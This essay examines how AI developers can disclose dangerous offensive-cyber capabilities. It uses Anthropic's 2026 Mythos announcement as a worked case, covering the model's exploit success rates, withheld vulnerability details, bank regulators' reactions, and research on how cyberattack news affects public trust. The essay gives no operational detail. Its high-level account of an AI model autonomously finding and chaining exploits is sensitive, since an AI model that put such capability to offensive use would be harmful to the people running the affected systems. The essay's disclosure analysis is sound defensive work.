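# How to announce dangerous AI hacking capabilities without harming public trust or helping attackers

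## How a true announcement can cause harm

A capability announcement is a public statement that an AI model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has yet misused the model. Several AI companies have made such statements about offensive cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in or cause damage. A prominent example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its model Claude Mythos. Such a statement can do harm even if it is entirely accurate, because people may lose trust in banks or voting systems that work, and attackers may learn where to look. Saying nothing also does harm, because the people who defend those systems then have no reason to prepare.

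### Locks, taps and replacement parts

Suppose a company has sold the same front-door lock to a million homes, and the lock opens if someone taps it in a particular spot while turning the handle. This flaw is a vulnerability, which in software is usually a mistake in the code. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about it, and during that time no fix exists. The tapping technique, or a gadget that does the tapping, is an exploit. The replacement part the company later sends its customers is a patch, which protects only the homes whose owners install it.

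Announcing a software flaw warns the people who use the software, but it also alerts attackers. The software industry usually handles this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes the details only after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet, were already a routine part of hacking before AI models could find them. CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners listed the 15 vulnerabilities that attackers most routinely exploited in 2023, and that attackers had first used most of them before a fix was available.

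Announcing that an AI system can examine any software and work out how to break into it is different from warning about a flaw in one program. People who read the announcement don't learn which of their programs are vulnerable, and they have no patch to install.

A capability announcement also differs from a report of an actual attack. Anthropic issued one of each within five months, and Jiwon Lim discusses both in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In November 2025 the company disclosed an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks. The April 2026 statement described what a model had done in testing, and Anthropic did not make that model generally available. Readers of such a statement must guess from test results what will happen outside the laboratory, whereas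 an attack report describes an event that already has victims and a date. Specialists find this hard too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the difficulty of assessing AI cyber capabilities as a major gap in the evidence. It notes that outside parties, using added software, have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured.

People tend to lose the difference between a test result and an attack when they retell an announcement. Tapestry Networks' *Tapestry Tech Disruption Summary July 2026* (2026) records a participant who accepted that the gain in capability was real but had heard from a friend that an organisation pointed Mythos at its own website and saw it broken into within ten minutes. "Mythos does not do that," the participant objected, since the model needs additional software and infrastructure to function. Three months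 after the announcement, a test result had become an anecdote about a break-in. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) gives a more public example, a post by the AI commentator Gary Marcus that put reports of AI agents accessing bank accounts beside reports of cyberattacks in Japan. Lawson argues that mixing attacks, discoveries and speculation in this way is a common tactic for raising fear.

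### Perception attacks

Election officials faced perception attacks before AI developers did. A perception attack, or perception hacking, is an attempt to make people believe that someone has compromised a system, whether or not anyone has. The term "perception hacking" became current in October 2020, when *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) explained why Facebook, where Gleicher was head of security policy, had just taken down three networks of fake accounts. He defined it as "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division". According to Gleicher, fake networks were finding it harder to go undetected long enough to build an audience, so their operators exploited the public's expectation of widespread interference to look more powerful than they were. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Russian actors falsely claimed to control the outcome. In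 2020, Iranian operators emailed people with unsubstantiated claims to have hacked voting systems.

A false claim to have hacked voter data is easy to make because the apparent proof is easy to get. In *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Cast Doubt* (2020), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that anyone can buy much US voter information or get it from public sources. A file of voters' names is therefore not evidence of a break-in. In *Just So You Know* (2024), the two agencies still described using such files as one of the most common tactics.

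Officials feared these claims because the losing side in an election has to believe the count. Jessica Brandt of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which monitors foreign interference, said in SecurityWeek's *In Election Hacking, Perception May be as Good as the Real Thing* (2020) that "you don't have to change a single vote" to call the process into question. The first volume of the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) reported no evidence that anyone had changed votes in 2016, but acknowledged that the committee's insight was limited. Russian operatives had, however, scanned state election networks and entered some of them. The committee reasoned that they may have been looking for weaknesses to use later, or that Moscow may have meant to damage confidence simply by letting Americans discover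 the activity.

If the second guess is right, a government warning would have completed what the Russians set out to do. Denis McDonough, who was President Obama's chief of staff at the time, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, for its third volume, that White House officials worried a public response might amount to doing "the Russians' dirty work".

Journalists soon used the term more broadly. In HPPR's *A 'Perception Hack'* (2020), the NPR correspondent Greg Myre applied it to small but real intrusions that cause little harm until officials and news organisations start talking about them. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told Myre that overreaction at home was the greater danger: "We do it unintentionally to ourselves most of the time." This broader sense doesn't require anyone to lie, so it is closer to the case of an AI developer with something true to disclose.

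### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A perception attack and a capability announcement both change what people believe about a system without changing the system. Most people can't inspect a bank's software or a state's voter database, so they judge by tone, source and what they already expected. In both cases, people who already expect disaster will conclude that the danger is greater than the speaker claimed.

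A capability announcement still differs greatly from a perception attack, which has a hostile author and a central claim that is often false. The announcement may be true and well meant, and the people who look after computer systems may need it. The model may also help them. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, said in The Star's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that Mythos scans vast amounts of code much faster and helps experienced staff cut down on false alarms. When the capability is real, a developer can't use the standard reply to a perception attack, that nothing happened. Any reassurance has to come from facts about what could prevent or limit harm, such as who can use the model, which patches are out, and what happens if a system fails.

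A true announcement could also make a later false claim easier to believe. The mechanism Gleicher describes depends on people already expecting interference, and a credible statement that AI can break into widely used software raises that expectation. Someone who later lies about having emptied a bank's accounts with AI should then need less proof. This is an inference from Gleicher's account, not a measured effect. People can also suspect an attack after an ordinary breakdown, even when nobody has falsely claimed one. In November 2026, a halt to US air traffic set off talk of a cyberattack. Fortune asked whether it was one and answered "Probably…not?", and Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, blamed human error and faulty equipment.

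### Harm from speaking

The least visible harm from a true announcement is that people may lose trust in systems that still work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler argue that cyberattacks have often done less physical damage than expected, and that their real damage has been to public confidence. Their evidence comes from an actual attack on a hospital, so it applies only indirectly to an announcement that disrupts no hospitals. Lost trust matters because it affects what people do. In 2020, Gleicher worried that invented stories of compromised election systems would keep voters at home.

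A true announcement can help attackers, which is the harm security specialists think of first. A well-intentioned demonstration can do this by accident. In July 2017, the hacker conference DEF CON invited its attendees to break into voting machines. Cortes (2017), who ran Virginia's Department of Elections, told Congress that one attendee posted the password for a voting system then in use in the state. Such slips are worse because attackers act quickly. According to Lim, they now begin scanning for a newly published vulnerability within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading the notice. An announcement with no technical detail may still create an attention hazard, meaning that news of a danger leads someone to pursue it who otherwise would not have.

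The remaining harm falls on defenders who believe the announcement and draw the wrong lesson. Lim warns that those who fixate on AI-made zero-days risk "preparing for the wrong fight". The figures in the analysis support this, at least for 2025. The security firm CrowdStrike found that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent in a year, but most relied on existing methods. About 82 percent of detected intrusions used no malicious software, and many succeeded through stolen or leaked passwords. A hospital that responds to a frightening headline by buying a tool to detect zero-days, and puts off requiring a second login step, is probably less safe than it could have been. Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *AI and Cyber*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that exaggerated fear of cyberwar has already led to misguided policy once and that AI is following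 the same path.

That argument can go too far. Figures from 2025 describe attackers who did not have the models of 2026, and Lim acknowledges that Mythos may advance what is technically possible. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* predicts greater risk to critical infrastructure worldwide, because such a model can combine several weaknesses to take full control of a system. A defender could reasonably accept both positions by fixing the passwords this month and planning to patch faster after that.

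### Harm from silence

The fullest record of the harm done by silence comes from the same 2016 election. Senior White House officials learned of the intrusion into the Democratic National Committee from the *Washington Post*. When the FBI alerted state technical staff in August, it sent them suspicious internet addresses but did not mention Russia. The Senate committee later concluded that the federal alerts lacked information, went to the wrong people, and gave states no clear reason to take this threat more seriously than any other. In a late September letter to state election directors, congressional leaders referred only to "malefactors". Senator Ron Wyden complained in his minority views that this word in no way conveyed the threat from a hostile state. The public statement naming Russia came on October 7, a month before the vote.

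The committee recommends that in future cases officials tell the public as soon as possible, clearly and briefly, even when the facts are incomplete, because delay gives inaccurate stories time to spread. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner in *Senate Intel Releases Bipartisan Report on Obama Admin Response* (2020), the committee's chairman, Richard Burr, called the fear of alarming people understandable but still faulted the administration for decisions that limited its own options.

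This judgement is made with hindsight, and nobody can say how voters would have taken an earlier warning. The case also involved an attack in progress, whereas a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model may have weeks in which no outsider has anything comparable. It can use that time to warn the people who maintain the affected software before it warns everyone. But other companies are building similar models, so one firm's silence does not keep the capability secret for long, and a hospital that has not been warned has no reason to hurry. *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC), advises organisations that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, which leaves them less time to patch. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories of an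 open letter made a similar case for hospitals and other companies.

### Justified and unjustified distrust

Not every fall in trust is damage. After the DEF CON demonstration, Virginia's election board met at short notice and heard a closed-door briefing on its touch-screen voting machines. Clara Belle Wheeler, one of the three members, had planned to vote against dropping the machines so close to an election, the Associated Press (2017) reported. She changed her mind, and the board voted unanimously to drop them. According to the state's press release in Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017), 22 localities used the machines. Cortes told Congress that about 59 days remained before the general election. Virginia kept the details of the flaws private because other states still used the same equipment.

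People were right to lose confidence in those machines. The Senate committee later judged that voting machines without a paper record were vulnerable to a committed attacker. Distrust is justified when a warning brings people's beliefs about a system's security closer to the truth.

Other conclusions from the same kind of demonstration were not justified. When DEF CON prepared to repeat the event in 2018, the association of US state election officials, NASS (2018), praised the aim of finding flaws but defended the states' own security work. Its main objection, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON Vote Hacking Village Refute NASS 'Unfair' Claims*, was that the setting "in no way replicates state election systems, networks or physical security". The officials had an interest in saying so, and a weak machine is still weak even if they are right. But because of the difference in setting,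 showing that a hacker with free access can open a machine does not show that someone changed the last election.

Announcers should therefore aim for public trust that matches the facts. A poll showing lower confidence in banks after an AI announcement isn't enough to show that the announcement did harm. One would also need to know how secure the banks were, and often nobody does. If a model finds thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, some of the earlier confidence in that software was misplaced. But a flaw doesn't necessarily lead to a disaster. Lim notes that many of the most damaging exploits Mythos produced chained several vulnerabilities together, and every link gives defenders a chance to catch the intruder.

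### The order of decisions

An announcer has to settle several questions in order, because the early answers limit the later ones. It first estimates how the news will affect public trust, and then how alarming headlines might lead people to queue outside a bank. Next it judges what attackers would learn, which determines what to withhold. Only then can it choose whom to tell first and when to go public. If a maintainer needs three weeks to write a patch, the announcement has to wait for it. Withholding details makes the claim harder for outsiders to believe, so the announcer needs a way to prove it without revealing anything dangerous. It then chooses the wording, and after publication it has to answer false claims of attacks and measure the results. Anthropic had to make most of these choices in April 2026, under close public attention.

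## A worked case from April 2026: Anthropic's Mythos announcement

The public learned about Mythos in three stages, and Anthropic chose the wording of only the second. Details leaked in March, Anthropic announced the model on April 7, and two days later reporters found out that US officials had called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss it.

### Before the announcement

By March 27, Fortune had reported details of the model found in an unsecured data cache. Investors reacted the same day. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that shares in the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5 percent, while Okta and Zscaler fell 6 percent.

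Anthropic also privately described the model's capabilities to senior US officials and important companies before the release, according to a source close to the matter cited in a Reuters report that Claims Journal carried as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). So some of the people who would have to answer questions about Mythos had heard of it before the public did.

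### What Anthropic published on April 7

Anthropic published two main texts that day. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out the plan and named the companies taking part. A longer technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave researchers the test results. Its central claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this.

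The post compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The team had both models try to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the test setup lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The figures therefore show a large gain in skill, but not how often Mythos could take over an ordinary person's computer through Firefox.

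Anthropic gave access to Mythos through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. The project included eleven outside launch partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

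### Where the warning and the reassurance stood

Anthropic put its most serious warning in the third paragraph of the launch page, writing that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be "severe". Its main reassurance came seven paragraphs later, where it wrote that "there is reason for optimism" because the same capabilities help people find and fix flaws.

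The technical post follows a similar order. Its first full section opens with the claim about every major operating system and browser and ends with a guarded forecast that defenders will "eventually" benefit more than attackers. The strongest reassurance in either text comes many pages later, in the conclusion: "In the long run, we expect that defense capabilities will dominate". The post warns in the next sentence that the transition "will be fraught", and it ends by saying that the threat "is not hypothetical".

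These reassurances are forecasts about the long run, and they would not have helped a reader who wanted to know whether a bank was safe that week. The texts did contain more useful facts. Anthropic was holding the model back, and maintainers had already patched the three flaws that the launch page used as examples. The technical post also reports a failure, in the middle of a passage written for specialists. Mythos found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did find ways for someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine to take full control.

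When Bloomberg and Reuters reported on the bank meeting later that week, both repeated the line about every major operating system and browser but left out the forecast about defence. The order of the text may not have mattered much, since reporters tend to prefer warnings to forecasts wherever they appear. Either way, anyone making a similar announcement can expect reporters to repeat the warning and omit the forecast.

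### The unpatched 99 percent

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were withholding details because over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. They published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of the secret reports, so that they could later prove what they had.

Much of the delay behind this figure came from Anthropic's own checking rather than from carelessness by software makers. To avoid flooding maintainers with poor reports, its staff sorted every finding, and hired professionals then confirmed the most serious ones before anyone told the maintainer. So many maintainers had probably not yet heard that they had anything to fix.

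The count of serious flaws needs similar caution because it is an estimate. Anthropic's launch page states that Mythos had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". According to the technical post, human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Anthropic projected from that sample to the rest, and wrote that it could not be certain how severe the remaining flaws were. The projection is reasonable given the high agreement rate, but the launch page, which more people can follow, presented it as a finding.

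### The meeting at the Treasury

Also on April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury in Washington. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed people who knew about the meeting.

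According to those people, the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Nobody reported that an attacker had used Mythos against a bank, and none of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. Bloomberg did highlight one browser flaw that could have let a malicious website read data from another site, such as a bank's.

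Some of Bloomberg's sources thought it was important that Powell, the head of the central bank, was there. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, so a warning from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of that dispute. These sources said Powell's presence made it clear that the concern was about the financial system as a whole.

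### How the meeting became news

Bloomberg broke the story on Thursday, April 9, and other outlets followed within a day, with different wording. In Bloomberg's headline, Bessent "urgently summons" the bankers, while Reuters wrote that he and Powell had "convened an urgent meeting". On Friday morning, Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) called it an "emergency meeting" over fears of a "critical threat to the finance industry".

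"Urgent" was a fair description, because officials had arranged the meeting at short notice. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News on Friday that there was "definitely a sense of urgency". "Summoned" was less informative, because many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their own lobby group. Hassett also said that "those bankers were in town for meetings that day" and that Bessent had brought them over to go through the risks. Semafor's "critical threat" went well beyond the possible future risks that Bloomberg's sources had described.

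The people at the meeting did little to correct any of this. The Fed and several banks declined to comment, and the Treasury did not respond. The officials had planned a private warning and apparently had no public statement ready in case it leaked.

The early headlines reported that officials feared Mythos, but not that they also wanted banks to use it. Late on Friday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported that officials were encouraging banks to look for their own flaws with the model. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were among those already testing it.

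News of the urgency seems to have reached other countries before the details did. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report from the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund, says that the "seeming urgency" of the Treasury meeting helped put senior officials and bankers outside the United States on high alert. This is the reporters' judgement, based on conversations at the event.

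The alarm of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, may well have come from reports of other officials' alarm. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that he told a New York audience on Tuesday, April 14, that the Gulf war had seemed the latest challenge until, "I think it was last Friday", he woke to news of the model. Anthropic had made its announcement on Tuesday of the previous week, but Friday was the day the bank meeting filled the news. Bailey was speaking loosely, though, and may have misremembered the day.

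### What officials and bankers said

Bailey's best-known remark was that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He then jokingly asked what he had done wrong in a past life. City AM's *Bank of England* reported that he had suggested Mythos was as large a threat to the global economy as the war in Iran. Bailey had named the two one after the other as worries for a central banker, but the comparison of their size was City AM's interpretation. He made the milder practical point that regulators needed to understand the model quickly.

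Other central bankers also stressed how little they knew. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said on April 17, "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point." His bank had discussed Mythos with the country's large lenders a week earlier. CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026) reports that he saw the model as one step in a continuing development that firms and regulators would have to manage permanently. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reports that, according to a Reuters source, European Central Bank supervisors planned to ask banks how prepared they were.

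The bankers sounded calmer. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said on April 20 that Mythos had not led to "panic or alarm bells ringing on our side", though banks had to consider it in their daily risk management. Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) notes that he was speaking as head of the German banks' association, which had set up a group to advise smaller banks. On April 22, a group convened by the Bank of England said British finance was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

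Banks have an interest in sounding calm, and neither statement came with evidence that an outsider could check. But Evident's *Much ado about Mythos* reports that one banker said in private that tests of the model had already turned up about a year's worth of updating and patching. If that is typical, the officials had good reason to hurry the banks, even though no attack was under way. The same article quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who compared the situation to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers", an early sign of the dispute over hype.

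Commentators went further than either group. Newspapers abroad reprinted the New York Times column *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, one of them under a headline saying the model "could be catastrophic". The column's proposals, such as controlling who receives these models and giving defenders time to fix their software, don't depend on that prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead said on April 13 in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* that Mythos was "not a special model", because other companies would soon have equally capable ones. That description makes Mythos sound less extraordinary but doesn't play down the danger.

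### Software and security shares

Share prices are a day-by-day record of how investors reacted, but the Iran war dominated the markets that week. A two-week ceasefire came late on April 7, the day of the Mythos announcement, and US shares surged the next day.

The clearest fall came on April 9, when the S&P 500 index of software and services companies was down 3.1 percent in the morning. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) linked the drop to Mythos. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that by the close Zscaler had lost 11.4 percent, and two Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had lost 7.5 percent and 3.9 percent.

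Anthropic's news probably caused some of this drop. *US stocks rise and oil prices trim their gains* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the wider market rose 0.6 percent that day. Security shares had also dropped in much the same way after the March leak. But there were other causes. A brokerage had downgraded Zscaler over weak demand and possible competition, and one analyst told Reuters that investors were again worried about private credit (loans made outside the banking system). The software index was down nearly 26 percent for the year, mostly from losses before April 9.

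Investors may also have feared AI competition rather than hackers, since many had spent months worrying that AI would replace the products these companies sell. One strategist told Reuters that Mythos both exposed the weakness of existing software and showed how fast AI was gaining on the firms that make it. A fall in CrowdStrike's share price could reflect either concern, so it is poor evidence that people had lost trust in computer security. The fall was also temporary. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*, a reposted market report, says that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks shares each rose more than 70 percent between April and the end of May, and credits Mythos with renewing interest in the sector.

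### Bank shares

The story of the Treasury meeting does not seem to have badly frightened bank investors. Any damage should have appeared on Friday, April 10. Half an hour before trading closed that day, financial shares as a group were down 1.0 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Three banks named in the news, whose heads had been at the meeting, did better than the sector as a whole: Goldman Sachs was up 0.3 percent, Citigroup was flat and Wells Fargo was down 0.3 percent.

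The broader market barely moved that day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 4/10/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 slipped 0.1 percent as investors waited for US-Iran talks and took in news of a sharp rise in inflation.

Bank shares rose over April as a whole. S&P Global's *US bank stocks follow the broader market higher in April* (2026) found a median return of 6.2 percent among 205 US banks, against more than 10 percent for the S&P 500. The April figures don't show whether the Mythos news contributed to that gap, because other events had already hurt bank shares. Bloomberg's *Bank Shares Walloped by More AI and ‘Cockroach’ Credit Woes* (2026) reported that an index of large bank shares fell 4.9 percent on February 27 amid fears about AI and bad loans. The index then fell by as much as 10 percent when the Iran war broke out, according to Hardy, in *US Earnings Schedule*.

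### Deposits and public trust

None of the April news and market reports gives a measured change in bank deposits or public trust. Nobody quoted in them described customers withdrawing money because of Mythos, and none cites a survey taken before and after the announcement. The Star asked whether the model could "spark a crisis of confidence" in the financial system but gave no figures.

The events of April 2026 therefore don't settle whether such announcements damage trust. Steady bank shares suggest that investors did not expect a run, but they don't show what customers thought. The reports do document alarm among officials, a burst of meetings, and a fall in software and security shares.

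### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The best evidence on what attackers did in the meantime comes from Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), an economist's study of public vulnerability records. It compares the named firms that had early access, nearly all of them launch partners, to technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

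The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer than before to fix them. Before the launch, attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds, in large part because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities while the number exploited stayed about the same. The steady number is more important than the falling share, because the new disclosures could easily have helped attackers exploit more vulnerabilities.

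This is evidence against the most catastrophic interpretations of the April announcement, at least for the large companies that had the model. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because Mosk could see when a company issued a patch but not whether the hospitals and small banks that used its software had installed it.

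## Estimating the effect on public trust

Without a measurement from April 2026, anyone planning a similar announcement has to estimate its effect on public trust from related research. Researchers have shown participants fictional news reports of cyberattacks, surveyed people living near a real attack, and tested warnings about AI capabilities where no attack had happened. The results conflict, partly because the studies measured different kinds of trust.

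As a rough estimate, an alarming announcement will probably lower trust slightly, on average, among the people who take it in. The drop may be larger among people who use the kind of system it concerns, and people may also lose some trust in systems it didn't mention. The average change across a whole country should be much smaller, because most people won't read the news closely.

### News of attacks and trust in the vote

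*Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) describes an experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers surveyed more than 3,000 voters before and after election day and showed them fictional but realistic breaking-news reports. Some voters watched a report of a cyberattack on election systems, others watched one about unrelated infrastructure, such as the power grid, and a control group got a neutral report. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average apart from the report, so a later difference in trust should come from what people watched.

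Reports of cyberattacks lowered trust in the election among supporters of both parties, even when the attacks were on the power grid or other utilities and had nothing to do with voting. The researchers think voters reasoned that if someone can hack the grid, voting machines can't be secure either. This spillover matters a great deal for an AI developer. A story about a power station is about one kind of target, but Anthropic's claim covered every major operating system and browser, so readers could apply it to whatever they already worried about.

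Belief that the count was accurate fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among people who had voted by mail and used no technology. The researchers attribute this to the threat feeling more personal to people who had just used a touchscreen. That may be right, but the researchers did not choose who voted on a machine, so machine and mail voters may also differ in age, party and where they live. Any of these could affect how they react to news of hacking.

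The essay gives no figure for either fall. "Nearly twice as much" could mean two points against one, or twenty against ten, and the full results were still under peer review when the essay appeared. Two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the result, but their candidate had just lost, and the essay gives no matching figure for Democrats in the control group. It also doesn't specify whether any of the fictional attacks failed, which would have been closer to an announcement with no victims. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alarm can spread from one system to another, but announcers can't use it to estimate how far trust would fall.

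### A real attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf

People may react differently to a fictional report in a survey than to the same news heard at home. A real attack in Germany let researchers avoid this problem. On the night of September 9, 2020, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays) spread through the Düsseldorf University Hospital and disabled thirty servers. The hospital had to send a 78-year-old patient who needed an emergency operation to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, and the patient died soon afterwards. Newspapers linked the death to the attack.

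Gomez and Shandler surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state about a week after the coverage peaked. They asked each person which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, listing the attack alongside invented events such as a fire at the city library. A little over half picked the attack. The researchers then matched these people with others of similar age, gender and income who had not heard of it, which left 595 people to compare.

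People who knew about the attack had less confidence that the German government and its security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks. The difference was 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.37, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

The researchers also measured anger and dread, and found more of both among people who knew about the attack. Dread means apprehension about harm to come, including a sense that the online world is deceptive and threatening. Shandler described the feeling in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024): "When faced with the unknown, people conjure visions of doom". Angrier people had more confidence in the government, and people who felt more dread had less. A one-point increase in dread lowered confidence by 0.37, nearly three times as much as a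 one-point increase in anger raised it (0.135).

The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that dread caused the fall in confidence. Knowing about the attack raised anger by 0.49 points and dread by 0.16. Multiplying each rise by that emotion's effect on confidence gives a gain of about 0.07 through anger and a loss of about 0.06 through dread. These nearly cancel out, so most of the 0.20-point fall must have another explanation. People may simply have concluded that a government unable to protect one hospital could not protect others.

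After an attack, people can be angry with the attacker and look to their government for protection. A capability announcement has no attacker, so any anger may fall on the developer, and the gain in confidence linked to anger, which partly offset the dread in Düsseldorf, may not appear. This is an inference, since the survey covered only an actual attack.

Gomez and Shandler advise leaders to release more information after an attack, because people who understand its limited scope feel less dread. The advice is sensible, but their survey offers only thin support for it. They asked respondents who knew about the attack where it happened, what software the attackers used, who was responsible and how it ended. Among those who could answer most of these questions, knowing about the attack was no longer clearly linked to lower confidence through dread. But only 15 percent of those who had heard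 of the attack, or about fifty people, knew all the details, and calmer people may be more willing to read detailed coverage of a cyberattack on a hospital.

A second article, *Trust at Risk* by Gomez and Shandler, examines whether people react more strongly to a cyberattack when they live closer to it. Like the first article, it reports on 707 German respondents. They are apparently the same people, so the two articles should count as one survey.

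### Three countries where trust in government held up

Experiments in three other countries found no such fall. Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to 607 people in the United States, 594 in the United Kingdom and 627 in Israel. They then measured trust in the government's ability to protect its citizens. The attacks did not lower that trust in the United Kingdom or Israel, and they raised it in the United States, an increase the researchers traced to anger.

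Political scientists have long observed that people tend to support their leaders after an attack from abroad, which they call rallying round the flag. The American result, a rise in trust after an attack, fits this pattern and agrees with the German finding that angrier people had more confidence in their government. An AI developer can't count on the same reaction because it is announcing its own product and has no foreign enemy to point to.

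### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because Shandler and his co-authors asked American voters about the election, while Matzkin and colleagues asked about the government. A person can doubt a voting machine and still expect the government to deal with whoever attacked it. Similarly, a bank customer who reads about Mythos may think better of the regulator that called the banks in and worse of the bank's app. For most announcers, trust in the particular system matters more because it determines whether people keep using it.

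That does not explain why the German survey found a fall and the three-country experiments did not, since both asked about the government's ability to protect people. The German respondents had lived through weeks of coverage of a real attack and a death, which is more upsetting than a simulation. But the survey did not randomly assign people to hear about the attack, and matching them by age, gender and income can't rule out that those who notice news of hacking already had less confidence in the authorities. The experiments avoid this problem, but their simulated attacks may be too mild. A capability announcement falls between the two, because nobody has been hurt, but the coverage is real and may last for weeks.

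People's existing beliefs also affect how they react to an attack. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already saw cyberattacks as threatening felt more threatened afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more convinced that they were.

An average can hide opposite reactions within an audience. Suppose 40 percent of people feel 0.3 points more threatened after an announcement, and the other 60 percent feel 0.2 points less threatened. The average change is zero, so a study that reports only the average will show no effect. But the 40 percent who feel more threatened are presumably the most likely to act on it.

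The wording of a survey question can similarly mislead, because people may expect more attacks but less damage. In *Cyberattack and Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere*, a survey by the Israeli security institute INSS, the share of people who thought a cyberattack scenario likely rose from 35 to 44 percent between two rounds, while the share who expected it to do high or very high damage fell from 44 to 34 percent. A pollster who asked only about likelihood would have reported growing alarm. The figures don't show what caused either change, but an announcer who wants to know whether people are frightened should ask about both likelihood and damage.

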